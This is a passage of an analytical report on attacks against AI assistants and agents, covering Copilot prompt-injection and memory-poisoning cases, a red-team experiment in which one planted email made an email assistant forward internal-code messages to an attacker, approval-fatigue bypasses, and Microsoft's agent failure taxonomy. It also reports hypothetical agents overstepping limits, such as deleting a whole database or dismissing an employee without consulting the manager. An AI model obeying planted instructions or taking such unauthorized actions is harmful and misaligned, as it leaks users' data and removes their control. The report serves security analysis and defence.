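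In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, a blog post about Ravia's article, the programmer Willison wrote that a dozen other products had already suffered similar attacks. He sees a danger in any system that combines access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these stops the theft. But an email assistant needs the first two to be useful, which is why so many fixes address the third.

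Varonis's findings show how a weakness can reappear in another product. On August 31, 2025, Varonis reported Reprompt, an attack on the consumer version of Copilot, and Microsoft patched it on January 13, 2026, according to BeyondMachines' *Reprompt*. The victim clicked a link that carried instructions into Copilot. SearchLeak, which became public five months after that patch, began the same way in the version for companies. Microsoft says it looks beyond each report for variants of the same problem. Either it missed this one, or the two products differed enough that fixing the first did not help with the second.

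Microsoft took longer still to patch Varonis's third discovery, CoSnitch. Varonis reported the flaw in December 2025, and Microsoft patched it on August 18, 2026, as CVE-2026-24301, with a CVSS score of 8.8. CoSnitch affected only the consumer Copilot. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that an attacker could steal what a victim had told Copilot, and also the contents of her Gmail or Google Drive if she had connected them. Under the severity table, that theft would be Critical or Important, depending on whether she had to click.

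CoSnitch had another effect that the table would not rate if someone reported it alone. A web page could plant instructions in Copilot's long-term memory when a user asked Copilot to summarize it. The United Nations University warns that such instructions could hide information from the user or make security warnings look harmless, both of which count as manipulated output. In February 2026, Microsoft described a hypothetical case of this kind of tampering, in which a finance chief asks an assistant to compare suppliers and the company commits millions based on a recommendation that somebody planted weeks before.

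Planted memories raise the same problem as the audit log. Microsoft says customers don't need to do anything about CoSnitch. The United Nations University says the planted instructions survive a password change, and that users can reliably remove them only by going through Copilot's memory settings by hand. Both can be true only if Microsoft removed the planted memories itself. Otherwise the patch only prevents new attacks, and Copilot still follows the planted instructions for people who were attacked earlier.

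Microsoft took longer to fix the flaws that let attacks work through the model than to fix the two logging flaws. EchoLeak took about five months, Reprompt four and a half, and CoSnitch eight, while the logging flaws took 44 days from Korman's report and 33 days from Datadog's. Five cases can't establish a rule, but the difference makes sense. Engineers restoring a missing log entry know what the finished fix looks like, but to stop a model from being fooled, they have to guess what the next attacker will write. A Critical rating can give that work top priority, but it doesn't make the work easier.

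Ordinary fixes can fail too. By March 2026, two of the four events that Datadog had reported were again missing from the logs some of the time. Datadog could check this by performing the same actions and looking at the log, but a defence against prompt injection is much harder to check. In February 2026, Microsoft wrote that it could no longer reproduce several reported behaviours in Copilot. This suggested that those particular inputs no longer worked, but it was much weaker evidence that reworded versions would also fail.

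Microsoft now advises customers to assume that indirect prompt injection is inevitable and to design their systems to contain it, but it also keeps adding filters. Since July 2026, it has scanned the incoming email of customers with certain security licences for instructions aimed at AI assistants, and it quarantines messages when it is confident that they are malicious (Microsoft, 2026). This scanning might well have caught an email like the one used in EchoLeak, but it is another probabilistic defence, and an attacker can test new wordings against it.

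Microsoft's researchers are also working on designs that don't depend on recognising an attack. One of them, FIDES, labels each piece of data by its source and enforces rules about what data with that label may influence, a technique called information-flow control. If Maria's assistant had just read an email from outside the company, such a rule could stop it from sending a salary file anywhere, however persuasive the email was. The same rule would also hinder her when a former employee asked for an old payslip.

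## How does the 2025 taxonomy sort the failures of AI agents?

On April 24, 2025, seven weeks before EchoLeak became public, the Microsoft AI Red Team published a list of 27 ways in which AI agents can fail. Some require an attacker, who might plant instructions in an agent's memory, while others can happen without one, such as when an agent deletes the wrong table. The list has no severity ratings. It is for people designing an agent or testing one before launch, and Microsoft recommends that engineers use it alongside their existing threat modelling.

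### What counts as an agent

Bryan, Severi and colleagues, in *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, take their definition of agents from the World Economic Forum: "autonomous systems that sense and act upon their environment to achieve goals." A thermostat would arguably qualify, so they also list five capabilities and note that most agents have some or all of them. An agent that manages an office's calendars could have all five:

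- **Autonomy:** it picks a time for a meeting without asking anyone.
- **Environment observation:** it reads everyone's calendars.
- **Environment interaction:** it moves other meetings out of the way.
- **Memory:** it stores the fact that one manager never takes calls before ten.
- **Collaboration:** it settles the time with another company's scheduling agent.

Agents that fit this definition differ a lot. Some wait for a user's request, while others monitor events and act on their own. Some follow fixed steps, and others are given only a goal. When several agents work together, one may direct the others, or they may all have to agree.

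To compile the taxonomy, Bryan and colleagues attacked Microsoft's own agents, asked groups across the company (including MSRC) to vet the results, and interviewed outside developers of agents. They also reviewed code, threat models and research on systems still in development. They don't mark which of the 27 failures came from tests and which are predictions, so an entry on the list is not evidence that the failure had ever happened.

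### The grid

The taxonomy sorts failures by what they harm and whether they are unique to agents. Security failures damage the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, while safety failures harm users or society. "Novel" failures occur only in agents, while "existing" failures also occur in chatbots and other generative AI systems. The taxonomy includes an existing failure only if agents make it more likely or more damaging.

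The last column of this table records whether the paper's own example involves an attacker.

| Cell | Failure mode | What happens | Attacker in the example? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel security | Agent compromise | An attacker gives an existing agent new instructions or a malicious model | Yes |
| Novel security | Agent injection | An attacker adds a malicious agent to a group | Yes |
| Novel security | Agent impersonation | A malicious agent passes for one that the others accept | Yes |
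| Novel security | Agent flow manipulation | An attacker stops, redirects or reorders the agents' work | Yes |
| Novel security | Agent provisioning poisoning | An attacker tampers with the process that creates new agents | Yes |
| Novel security | Multi-agent jailbreaks | Agents assemble a jailbreak between them, which gets past filters | Yes |
| Novel safety | Intra-agent responsible AI issues | A user reads harmful material in the agents' messages to each other | No |
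| Novel safety | Harms of allocation | An agent serves some users better than others | No |
| Novel safety | Organisational knowledge loss | Staff no longer know how to do what the agents do for them | No |
| Novel safety | Prioritisation leading to user safety issues | An agent puts its objective ahead of people or other systems | No |
| Existing security | Memory poisoning and theft | An attacker plants instructions in an agent's memory | Yes |
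| Existing security | Targeted knowledge base poisoning | Someone plants false material in the files an agent consults | Yes |
| Existing security | Indirect prompt injection (XPIA) | An agent follows instructions in outside content | Yes |
| Existing security | Human-in-the-loop bypass | An attacker gets around a step that needs a person's approval | Yes |
| Existing security | Function compromise | An attacker takes over a tool that the agent uses | Yes |
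| Existing security | Incorrect permissions | An agent has more access than its user, and an attacker exploits it | Yes |
| Existing security | Resource exhaustion | An attacker makes an agent use up computing capacity | Yes |
| Existing security | Insufficient isolation | An agent's actions reach systems outside its intended scope | Yes |
| Existing security | Excessive agency | An agent with too little direction does more than anyone expected | No |
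| Existing security | Loss of data provenance | Data loses its labels as it passes between agents | No |
| Existing safety | Insufficient transparency and accountability | Nobody can reconstruct why an agent made a decision | No |
| Existing safety | User impersonation | An agent passes for a human | No |
| Existing safety | Parasocial relationships | A user becomes attached to an agent and suffers for it | No |
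| Existing safety | Bias amplification | An agent absorbs a prejudice from a user or another agent and repeats it | No |
| Existing safety | Insufficient intelligibility for meaningful consent | A request for approval leaves out what the user needs to know | No |
| Existing safety | Hallucinations | An agent presents false information as fact | No |
| Existing safety | Misinterpretation of instructions | An agent acts on something the user didn't mean | No |

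Although the name of one entry includes memory theft, its description covers only poisoning.

### What the failures look like

Most of the novel attacks exploit how agents interact. In one of the paper's scenarios, a group of agents makes decisions by consensus, and an attacker tips every later decision by adding ten more agents instructed to vote the same way. In another, the attacker adds an agent called "security_agent" to a system that already has one, so work meant for the real security check goes to the attacker's agent.

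The novel safety failures don't require such trickery. One agent, assigned to add records to a database, deletes all the existing ones to make room when storage runs low. This serves its objective, and nobody had given it a rule about the old records. A second agent, assigned to produce a harmful compound in a laboratory, runs the experiment while people are in the room. Both examples belong to the same taxonomy entry, prioritisation, which would make that entry very hard to rate. In a third, less harmful example, nobody has told a calendar agent whose time matters most, so it favours users in the United States and gives colleagues elsewhere the inconvenient hours.

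Excessive agency is one of the existing security failures. In the paper's example, a manager asks an agent for advice about an underperforming employee, and the agent, which can use every function of the personnel system, dismisses the employee without consulting the manager. In the example of human-in-the-loop bypass, an attacker triggers so many requests for approval that the user gets tired of reading them and approves the malicious one. In another example, an employee adds praise for himself to the files that an agent uses to write performance reviews.

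The existing safety failures range from mishandled data to emotional harm. In one example, an agent asks permission to send an email without mentioning the recipients or the contents. The user agrees, and the agent sends a sensitive document to people who shouldn't have it. In another, a user discussing a record in a database table tells the agent to "get rid of it", and the agent deletes the whole table. In a third, a vulnerable user falls in love with a personalised agent, then feels bereaved when an update resets its personality.

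### Eight effects, including misalignment

Bryan and colleagues list eight effects that these failures can have:

- agent misalignment
- agent action abuse, where an attacker uses the agent's abilities for a malicious task
- agent denial of service
- incorrect decisions by the system or its user
- loss of users' trust
- effects outside the environment where the agent was supposed to work
- harm to the user, physical or psychological
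- loss of knowledge or skills by a person, an organisation or society

The 2025 taxonomy defines misalignment as the pursuit of "an intent and purpose not desired by the user or creator". It can come from flawed data, a flawed model or an attack. Many AI safety researchers use the word more narrowly, for unwanted goals that a system acquired in training. Under Microsoft's definition, a well-trained agent can become misaligned when an attacker's email redirects it. In action abuse, by contrast, the agent keeps its original purpose but also serves the attacker's. For example, an email assistant might answer a customer correctly and then send a copy to the attacker.

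The paper assigns effects only to the ten novel failures. All six attacks have the same six effects, so the effects don't help rank them. Misalignment is one of the six, but the paper doesn't list it under any of the four safety failures, not even the one with the database agent. The omission is odd because the paper's definition explicitly allows for misalignment without an attacker, and no user or creator wanted an empty database, even though the agent arguably pursued exactly the objective it had.

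### The design advice

Bryan and colleagues want developers to deal with these failures while designing the agent. They first recommend giving each agent a unique identifier, so that developers can give it its own permissions and see in the logs which agent did what. If the other agents checked identifiers instead of names, they would be less likely to mistake the second "security_agent" for the first.

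To protect memory, the taxonomy advises developers to limit which components can read or write each part of it, and to let users inspect and correct what the agent has stored. The agent shouldn't trust something merely because it is in memory, since in an experiment Microsoft's team poisoned an agent's memory with a single email.

Control flow means the order in which the agents work and the tools they can use at each point. Developers can set parts of it with deterministic rules, like some of Copilot's defences. A rule could require a person's approval before any deletion, for instance. Such rules make an agent less useful, and the taxonomy leaves this trade-off to each system's developers.

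Isolation limits what an agent can access. The agent that advised the manager, for example, did not need the ability to dismiss anyone. To get meaningful consent, developers should show users what they are approving, which presumably includes an email's recipients and attachments. The taxonomy warns that software has a poor record of getting such consent, and that attackers already know how to wear people down with repeated requests. Logs should contain enough detail to explain a decision afterwards and to reveal an attack in time to respond.

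The paper describes indirect prompt injection as potentially the most significant failure, because so many agents read outside data and because these injections lead to other failures. It recommends trusting outside data less and separating it from instructions.

Much of this advice protects against both attacks and the agent's own mistakes. For example, an agent that can't dismiss employees won't dismiss one by mistake or because an attacker has hijacked it.

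### Does the grid hold up?

The taxonomy defines security and safety failures by the kind of damage they cause, but its examples mostly divide them by whether there is an attacker. Fourteen of the 16 security examples have an attacker, if the employee who praises himself counts as one, and none of the 11 safety examples does. The taxonomy thus largely keeps the 2019 division between intentional and unintentional failures under new names.

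Excessive agency is one of the two exceptions. Nobody attacks the personnel system, and the main victim is the person who loses a job. The dismissal could count as a loss of integrity, because nobody authorised the change to the system. But the same reasoning would make the deleted database a security failure, and Microsoft puts that under safety. Microsoft also puts the mistakenly deleted table and the leaked document under safety, although the first is a loss of availability and the second a loss of confidentiality.

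Security in the grid covers more than the agent's own system. Several of the security examples involve an agent leaking data from somewhere else, such as personnel files, so a company's database can't be excluded from security just because it is separate from the agent.

This could matter in a company where one team handles security and another handles responsible AI. The vague request for approval would go to the responsible AI team, although an attacker who noticed it could use it to get documents sent out. The taxonomy also puts missing records of an agent's decisions under safety, but MSRC treated the missing entries in Copilot's audit log as a security problem and rated them an Important vulnerability.

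"Novel" here means only that a failure is new compared with chatbots. The database agent closely resembles the 2019 robot that knocks over a vase. Bryan and colleagues call organisational knowledge loss a form of overreliance, which doesn't require an agent.

The list also mixes causes, routes of attack and results. Incorrect permissions are a cause, indirect prompt injection is a route of attack, and agent compromise is often the result. Suppose an attacker's email tells Maria's payroll assistant to send copies of salary files to a stranger from now on, and the assistant stores the instruction. That is indirect prompt injection, memory poisoning and agent compromise at once. If Maria then approves the sending because she is tired of being asked, it is also human-in-the-loop bypass. Pai objected to the same kind of mixture in the 2019 taxonomy. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure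 modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) concedes that the team hadn't sufficiently separated how an attacker compromises an agent from what the attacker wants it to pursue.

*AgentDoG* (2026), a paper from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, makes a similar complaint about agent taxonomies in general. It argues that parallel lists of security and safety risks produce overlapping labels, and it describes each failure on three separate axes: where the risk came from, what the agent did and what harm followed. The deletion of the database might be classified as a failure of the agent's own reasoning that led to a bad plan and then to a loss of system integrity, and nobody would have to decide whether it was a security or a safety failure. But the axes are hard to keep apart in practice. The paper treats unauthorised access as a harm in its introduction and as a behaviour in the next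 section.

The AI Red Team already had a scheme that could have prevented much of the overlap. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) recorded the actor, the techniques, the weakness and the impact separately, and the actor could be a scammer or an ordinary user. Most of the same people wrote the agent taxonomy three months later. They don't explain why they chose a grid, but a one-page list of names is probably easier for a designer to work through, and listing the same weakness twice does little harm. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), which separates the way an agent fails from the resulting hazard, presents its own sorting as "solely" a heuristic. Lists remain popular, and Microsoft says Bryan and his colleague Daniel Jones later sat on the review board for one by the security organisation OWASP.

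### The scores that the paper leaves out

Bryan and colleagues call their work a failure mode and effects analysis. Reliability engineers developed this method in the late 1950s to study malfunctions in military systems. A team goes through a system part by part, asking how each part could fail, why, and what would happen next. In the classical version, the team also scores each failure from 1 to 10 for its severity, for how often it occurs, and for how hard it is to detect. It then multiplies the three scores:

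risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

The team works on the failures with the highest scores first, but Microsoft published no such scores for agents. The white paper singles out indirect prompt injection but otherwise hardly ranks the failures, although it suggests that agent impersonation usually does less damage than agent compromise.

The scores below are invented, and serve only to show how the method would work on four of the paper's examples.

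| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A planted document makes an agent send files to an attacker | 9 | 4 | 8 | 288 |
| A calendar agent gives colleagues abroad the worst hours | 3 | 8 | 8 | 192 |
| A database agent deletes the old entries | 9 | 3 | 4 | 108 |
| A personnel agent dismisses an employee | 8 | 3 | 3 | 72 |

Scores like these would put attacks and accidents on one scale. Designers would also have to consider how anyone would find out about a failure. A dismissed employee will probably complain the same day, but the calendar agent could go on favouring one country unnoticed for years. The scores also show what a remedy is meant to change. Requiring approval for dismissals would lower the occurrence score, while a monthly report on who gets the late meetings would lower the detection score.

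The table looks much more exact than it is. It gives inconvenient meetings a product of 192 and the loss of every old record 108, yet few people would consider the meetings nearly twice as urgent. If someone changes the database agent's occurrence score from 3 to 6, its product rises to 216 and overtakes the calendar's. In 2025 nobody could have shown which score was right. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), published that August, acknowledges that there was little data on real failures of agent systems. Occurrence is even harder to estimate for attacks, because one that nobody uses today may be widespread a week after someone publishes it.

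Multiplying the scores is also questionable. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, explain that the scores only rank failures. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product has no clear meaning. The product can take only 120 of the values from 1 to 1,000, and 24 different combinations of scores give the 72 in the last row. One of them is a severity of 1, an occurrence of 8 and a detection score of 9, so a trivial failure that is frequent and hard to detect would tie with a wrongful dismissal.

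Shebl and colleagues also compared the method with real incidents. Two teams at English teaching hospitals had analysed how their staff used two antibiotics. Neither team listed missed doses, the most common type of failure in the hospitals' incident reports. The teams expected most of the failures they listed to happen at least once a month, while the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. The comparison used only 22 incidents, and hospital staff don't report everything, so the teams' frequency estimates may have been more accurate. The omission of missed doses is harder to explain this way, and people listing the failures of a new technology have even less experience to draw on.

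The car industry, where the method is a standard tool, has moved away from multiplying scores. AIAG (2019), an American industry group, and its German counterpart replaced the product with tables in which engineers look up a priority for each combination of scores. The tables give severity the most weight and are closer to Microsoft's bug bar than the product was.

Some recent work on AI rates risks in words instead of numbers, which avoids false precision, but the ratings are still guesses. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies the method to deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims during training but has different ones. It rates the severity as catastrophic, the occurrence as low but not zero, and the chance of detection as extremely low, and it concludes that the failure is extremely critical. Almost any catastrophic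 failure that is hard to detect would get the same result, however unlikely it was. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) presents its severity ratings more cautiously, as illustrative judgements that nobody has validated. One of its criteria is whether the harm is reversible, which would help distinguish between the paper's examples, since a company can reinstate an employee but can't restore a database without a backup.

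The rest of the method is useful even without scores. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) links failure modes to their causes, the signals that would reveal them and the controls that would limit them. For the database agent, the cause could be an objective that mentions only new entries, the signal could be a sudden drop in the number of records, and the control could be a rule that the agent can't delete anything. An engineer could start work with that information, but she would still have to decide which of the 27 failures to tackle first.

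## What did tests of working agents confirm or change in the taxonomy?

Test results can help an engineer choose among the taxonomy's 27 failures. The 2025 white paper included one such result, from an experiment in which Bryan and colleagues poisoned an email assistant's memory. A year later, the Microsoft AI Red Team revised the taxonomy after attacking agents already in use.

### A poisoned memory

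The team built its assistant on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The assistant could answer an incoming email, ignore it or notify its user. Its memory had separate areas for facts, past events and procedures, and the assistant decided for itself what to store and when to look something up.

The attack began with one email that looked like routine work but told the assistant to send an outsider any future correspondence about the company's internal code. The assistant stored this instruction. The team then tested the assistant on 30 ordinary emails, ten for each of the three possible actions. Only the ten that needed an answer were about the code, so only those could set off the attack.

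The attack worked on four of the ten. In the other six cases, the assistant had answered without checking its memory. The team then changed the assistant's standing instructions, telling it to search its memory before responding to any email and to save new information relevant to its user's work. After that, the assistant checked its memory every time and forwarded more than 80% of the relevant emails to the attacker.

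A developer might make exactly this change to get better answers, since an assistant that looks things up is usually more helpful than one that doesn't. To see why it also helped the attacker, split the success rate in two:

success rate = share of emails for which the assistant checks its memory × share of those checks after which it follows the planted instruction

In the first test, this was 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. In the second, the assistant always checked its memory, so the first factor rose to 1 and the other was above 0.8. The result rose because the assistant consulted the poisoned memory more often, not because it had become easier to fool.

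With only ten emails, four successes are compatible with a true success rate between about 12% and 74% (95% confidence interval). Bryan and colleagues give no exact count for the second test, but if they ran the same ten emails once, "more than 80%" means nine or ten successes. A difference as large as four against nine would occur by chance about 6% of the time if the new instructions had no effect. The explanation is more convincing than the numbers, because all six failures had the same cause and the new instructions removed it. But the tests covered only one assistant and one kind of planted instruction, and newer models may behave differently.

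The user might not have noticed the attack, because the assistant still handled unrelated emails correctly. In one version of the attack, the assistant often mentioned the forwarding in its answer, which made it easy to spot, but the team found another version that was much harder to notice.

This attack would be Critical under Microsoft's severity table whether it succeeded 40% or 90% of the time, although MSRC can consider ease of exploitation.

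Bryan and colleagues suggest requiring outside approval or validation before the assistant stores anything, and checking that a retrieved memory is relevant and accurate before the assistant acts on it. Requiring approval would make the assistant less convenient, and Maria would probably turn off her payroll assistant's memory if she had to confirm every fact before it was stored.

### Why Microsoft revised the list

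Microsoft gives four reasons for version 2.0 of the taxonomy, which it issued in June 2026. One is the sudden popularity of open-source software for building agents. OpenClaw, which launched that January, led to more than 2,100 agents within 48 hours. A security audit soon afterwards found 512 vulnerabilities, including one that let an attacker run code after a single click. In the first week, over 1,800 exposed installations were leaking access keys and other credentials. OpenClaw's marketplace contained 336 malicious add-ons, including some that posed as trading bots to steal credentials.

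Another reason is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which became the usual standard for connecting models to outside tools. MCP-related software accumulated 99 CVEs in 2025. Agents that operate a computer through its screen also moved from research into production. Finally, the AI Red Team had spent twelve months attacking deployed agents, so it no longer had to rely mainly on interviews and threat models.

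Many of OpenClaw's problems, such as exposed credentials and remote code execution, seem like those of ordinary insecure software and would have been familiar to MSRC twenty years ago. The seven additions to the taxonomy mostly concern how agents differ from ordinary software. The scenarios in this table are invented.

| Addition | Definition | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | An outside component, such as a plugin or prompt template, brings in plain-language instructions that change the agent's behaviour | Maria's company installs a currency converter whose description tells her assistant to share salary figures with the supplier |
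| Goal hijacking | Instructions that seem to fit the task quietly replace the agent's final goal, without fully compromising the agent | An assistant comparing pension providers starts working to get one of them chosen |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent claims a false identity or extra permissions, and the agent directing the work doesn't check | A scheduling agent claims to act for the finance director and receives the salary file |
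| Computer-use agent visual attack | Something on the screen looks harmless to people but carries instructions for the agent | An assistant filling in a web form obeys a picture that Maria sees as a logo |
| Session context contamination | Material from early in a session biases the agent's later reasoning, and no single step sets off a safety control | A document read in the morning makes the assistant too trusting of an invoice in the afternoon |
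| MCP or plugin abuse | An attacker exploits the trust built into the protocols that connect agents to tools | A malicious weather tool changes how the assistant uses the genuine payroll tool |
| Capability or architecture disclosure | The agent reveals internal details, such as its tools, its memory interfaces or its rules for requesting approval | The assistant gives a stranger a list of its tools and the actions that need Maria's approval |

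Microsoft's announcement doesn't give a new total. If the team kept all 27 original entries, version 2.0 has 34.

The new entries overlap with each other and with the old ones. A malicious tool description could count as supply chain compromise or plugin abuse. The first version's entry for indirect prompt injection covered any data source that an agent reads, so it already applied to screens, although Microsoft says the visual attack has "no meaningful precedent" in that version. A separate entry may still be useful, because a tester who has checked emails and documents might not think to check pictures.

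Microsoft added goal hijacking to separate an attacker's aim from how the attacker gets in, but the list still mixes the two. Goal hijacking is a result and the visual attack listed next to it is a method of entry, so one attack could easily fit both categories.

All seven additions are about security. One of them, an agent revealing its design, might happen with a curious user who means no harm, but the other six describe manipulation by an attacker or a compromised component. Microsoft's announcement reports nothing new about agents that delete the wrong records or favour one group of users. This may be because the testing team spent the year attacking agents.

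*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026) returns to an older kind of supply chain attack, in which someone corrupts a coding agent's model beforehand through poisoned datasets or checkpoints (saved copies of a model). The corrupted model can then trigger remote code execution. The supply chain entry in version 2.0 instead emphasises plain-language instructions that an agent reads while it works. The older attack is close to the poisoning and backdoors of the 2019 taxonomy, and to the category that Microsoft dropped from its AI severity table. MSRC could presumably still rate the code execution under its older bug bars.

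### How often did the attacks work?

The AI Red Team got past human approval steps at "very high frequency", more consistently than it exploited any other failure. It observed indirect prompt injection and memory poisoning at "high frequency", often together. Injection through outside content was the most reliable way into a system, and one successful injection could plant a memory that affected later sessions, as in the email assistant experiment. Session context contamination was "highly effective" and hard to detect, because each step looked normal and most of the systems didn't analyse behaviour across a whole session.

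Microsoft's announcement gives no counts or denominators for these words. "High frequency" could mean the share of agents that the team broke into, the share of attempts that worked or the number of times a failure appeared in reports. These measures can produce very different rankings. Suppose the team tries to plant memories in 20 agents and succeeds with 12, then tries a visual attack on the only three agents that use a screen and succeeds with all of them. Memory poisoning would appear four times as often in the reports, but the visual attack would have the higher success rate, 100% against 60%. Testers also tend to start with techniques that worked last time, which makes those techniques look even more common.

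Despite its limits, the 2025 experiment is more informative here because readers know the figure was four out of ten.

These findings support at least one prediction by Bryan and colleagues, who had called indirect prompt injection potentially the most significant failure for agents. Microsoft says the tests also "falsified" some predictions, but its announcement doesn't name any of them. It is unclear what "falsified" means here, since a failure that didn't occur in a year of tests could still happen. The main findings don't name any of the six attacks that the 2025 list called novel, such as adding a malicious agent to a group. These attacks may have been rare, or the team may have tested few systems with several agents.

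Data on real attackers look rather different. Mondaq's *Every AI Agent In Your Enterprise Needs A Human* reports figures from Microsoft's 2026 Digital Defense Report, which cover attacks on AI workloads in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, over 90 days:

| Type of activity | Share of observed attack activity |
|---|---|
| Malicious links delivered through the output of models and tools | 52% |
| Jailbreaks and attempts to bypass safety measures | 16% |
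| Abuse of tools and agents | 12% |
| Abuse of identities and credentials | 10% |

These percentages are shares of a defined total, but they describe what Microsoft noticed attackers doing, not which attacks succeeded or did the most damage. Session context contamination would rarely appear in such data if it is as hard to detect as the AI Red Team says. The same report describes attackers as only "beginning to explore" direct attacks on companies' agents. The red team's results are therefore better evidence of what a skilled attacker could do than of what most attackers do now.

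Microsoft has made its design advice stricter as a result. In 2025 it recommended giving each agent a unique identifier, but it now wants agents in high-risk systems to prove their identity cryptographically, so that a false claim to be the finance director's agent would fail. It tells developers to treat a tool's description as code and to lock its version so that a supplier can't change it unnoticed. It also recommends requiring more approval for actions that are hard to undo or could do widespread damage, and limiting how much outside material can influence one session.

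### Should it count as a flaw when an agent reveals its design?

The AI Red Team and MSRC seem to disagree about capability disclosure. Microsoft's announcement of version 2.0 calls it "a key enabler of follow-on attack paths". Many of the team's most damaging attacks depended on details of the agent's design or abilities, which the testers could often get just by asking. But Microsoft's severity table doesn't count extracting a service's system prompt as a vulnerability, and researchers earn no bounty for doing it in Copilot. The table has no row for an agent's list of tools, its memory interfaces or its approval rules, so MSRC would have to use its discretion. The table rates the theft of a confidential model's architecture as Critical, but this covers the design of the model, not of the agent around it.

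The argument for taking disclosure seriously is that an attacker who knows an agent's tools and when it asks for approval can plan an attack in advance, which brings a black-box attack closer to a white-box one. Microsoft accepts that a prompt leaked from a simple chatbot mostly just embarrasses the chatbot's owner, but the same leak from an agent is more useful to an attacker because the agent can act on what it is told.

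*Copilot Exposed Its Own Vulnerabilities When Prompted* (Alger, 2026) describes how Varonis researchers found CoSnitch, the flaw in the consumer version of Copilot. They asked Copilot how a prompt could run without the user's involvement, and Copilot replied that it couldn't. They kept asking why, and each answer narrowed their search. Notebookcheck reports that, in the middle of a refusal, Copilot revealed an undocumented feature and the safeguards around it. The resulting attack could steal a user's data after one click. If Copilot had disclosed less about its own workings, the researchers might have needed much longer.

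There are also good arguments for MSRC's position. Cryptographers have long held that a system should remain secure even if the attacker knows how it works. A leaked prompt does damage only through a flaw it helps an attacker find, and MSRC can rate that flaw. Notebookcheck reports that CoSnitch was "rated critical". If this is Microsoft's own rating, it is one step higher than the table's rating for a one-click theft.

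If MSRC also rated the leaks, developers might work on hiding weak controls instead of strengthening them. Staff would also have to check whether each leaked prompt was real, since a model can invent a convincing one. And secrecy is of limited use for agents built with open-source software, because anyone can read much of their design.

Microsoft's own account of the tests partly supports MSRC's position. Microsoft says disclosure opened attack paths that "would otherwise have required external reconnaissance", which suggests that some of the attacks would have succeeded without disclosure, but more slowly.

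The two positions are partly compatible because the taxonomy is for people designing and testing agents, who should avoid helping attackers even a little, while the severity table is for deciding which reports need a fix. But an agent's system prompt may well describe its tools and approval rules, so the exclusion can cover the details that the AI Red Team found so useful. A researcher who finds only a system prompt leak has little reason to report it, and Microsoft can fix the flaw that the leak led to without fixing the leak itself.

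Microsoft's Windows rule raises the rating of a flaw that combines with intended behaviour, but it can't apply to the disclosure of approval rules or tool details as long as MSRC doesn't count that disclosure as a flaw. If MSRC gave it even a Low rating, it could raise that rating when a researcher demonstrates what the details make possible.

How much difference this would make depends on how many attacks would fail without the leaked details. Microsoft could measure that by giving one group of testers an agent's design, withholding it from a similarly skilled group, and counting the attacks each group completes in the same time.

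## Which harms have no place in the severity ratings?

MSRC has no severity rating for several kinds of AI harm, though it accepts reports of some of them. For example, a chatbot may give dangerous advice, an agent may do damage while pursuing its task, or a product may make small mistakes millions of times. A leaked list of an agent's tools matters because an attacker might use it, but many of these other harms involve no theft of data, and some involve no attacker.

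### Harmful content and jailbreaks

When someone reports one of the eleven kinds of harmful content on Microsoft's list, MSRC decides only whether the report is in scope for investigation. Microsoft says the decision depends on things like how deep the model's answer goes and whether the information is available elsewhere. MSRC mostly investigates finished services, not experimental ones.

Suppose a jailbreak makes Copilot explain how to produce a toxic gas. Microsoft's category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm covers information that the public can't readily get, so an answer that only repeats an encyclopedia falls outside it. If the answer goes further, the report is probably in scope. The list also includes "inappropriate language", so MSRC could give the same label to a report about the homework helper that swore.

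Some categories depend on intent. False information about an election counts only if someone meant to mislead others, so a chatbot that gets a polling date wrong by accident doesn't fit. The fairness category has no such condition and covers any unequal treatment or worse service for a demographic group.

MSRC refuses reports of sexual material involving children and sends people to the product's own reporting tools or to another Microsoft page. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *FLARE-AI*, a study of how people report AI problems, that even possessing or submitting the evidence may be illegal.

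Microsoft says it welcomes reports about safety and societal harm and uses them to inform its standards and product discussions. It doesn't mention a deadline for fixing the reported problems. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that the AI Red Team works with Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI to define harmful content, following an internal rulebook called the Responsible AI Standard.

Google and OpenAI also separate content from security. Google defines four kinds of prompt attack but accepts only three in its vulnerability programme, and OpenAI has separate forms for reporting harmful content and vulnerabilities.

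Severity scales for jailbreaks exist outside Microsoft, and its AI Red Team has worked on something similar for harm to chatbot users in distress. Team members played such users, including people who had lost a loved one or were thinking of self-harm. As of January 2025, they were still drafting guidelines with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine to separate acceptable replies from risky ones and sort the possible harms to the user by severity. The guidelines were meant for testers, but they suggest that Microsoft thinks such harms can be rated.

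Bullwinkel and colleagues also think that harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user comes across it by accident than when someone gets it with a jailbreak. Security staff usually think the opposite, since an accident involves no attacker.

On its "AI Safety Acknowledgements" page, MSRC thanks researchers for finding "security vulnerabilities" in Microsoft's AI services. The page lists one person, David Noever of the company PeopleTec, with a date in January 2025 and the words "Ai Safety". It doesn't describe what he found, so it is impossible to tell whether Microsoft credits reports of harmful content.

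### Copilot and the confidential emails

On January 21, 2026, Copilot Chat began summarising emails that companies had labelled confidential. Companies can combine these labels with rules, called data loss prevention policies, that keep automated tools away from the emails, but a coding error made Copilot ignore the labels in users' Drafts and Sent Items folders. Knutsson reports in *Why the Microsoft 365 Copilot bug matters for data security* that Microsoft began rolling out a fix in early February. Microsoft tagged the problem as an advisory, which usually indicates a limited impact, and didn't disclose how many organisations it had affected.

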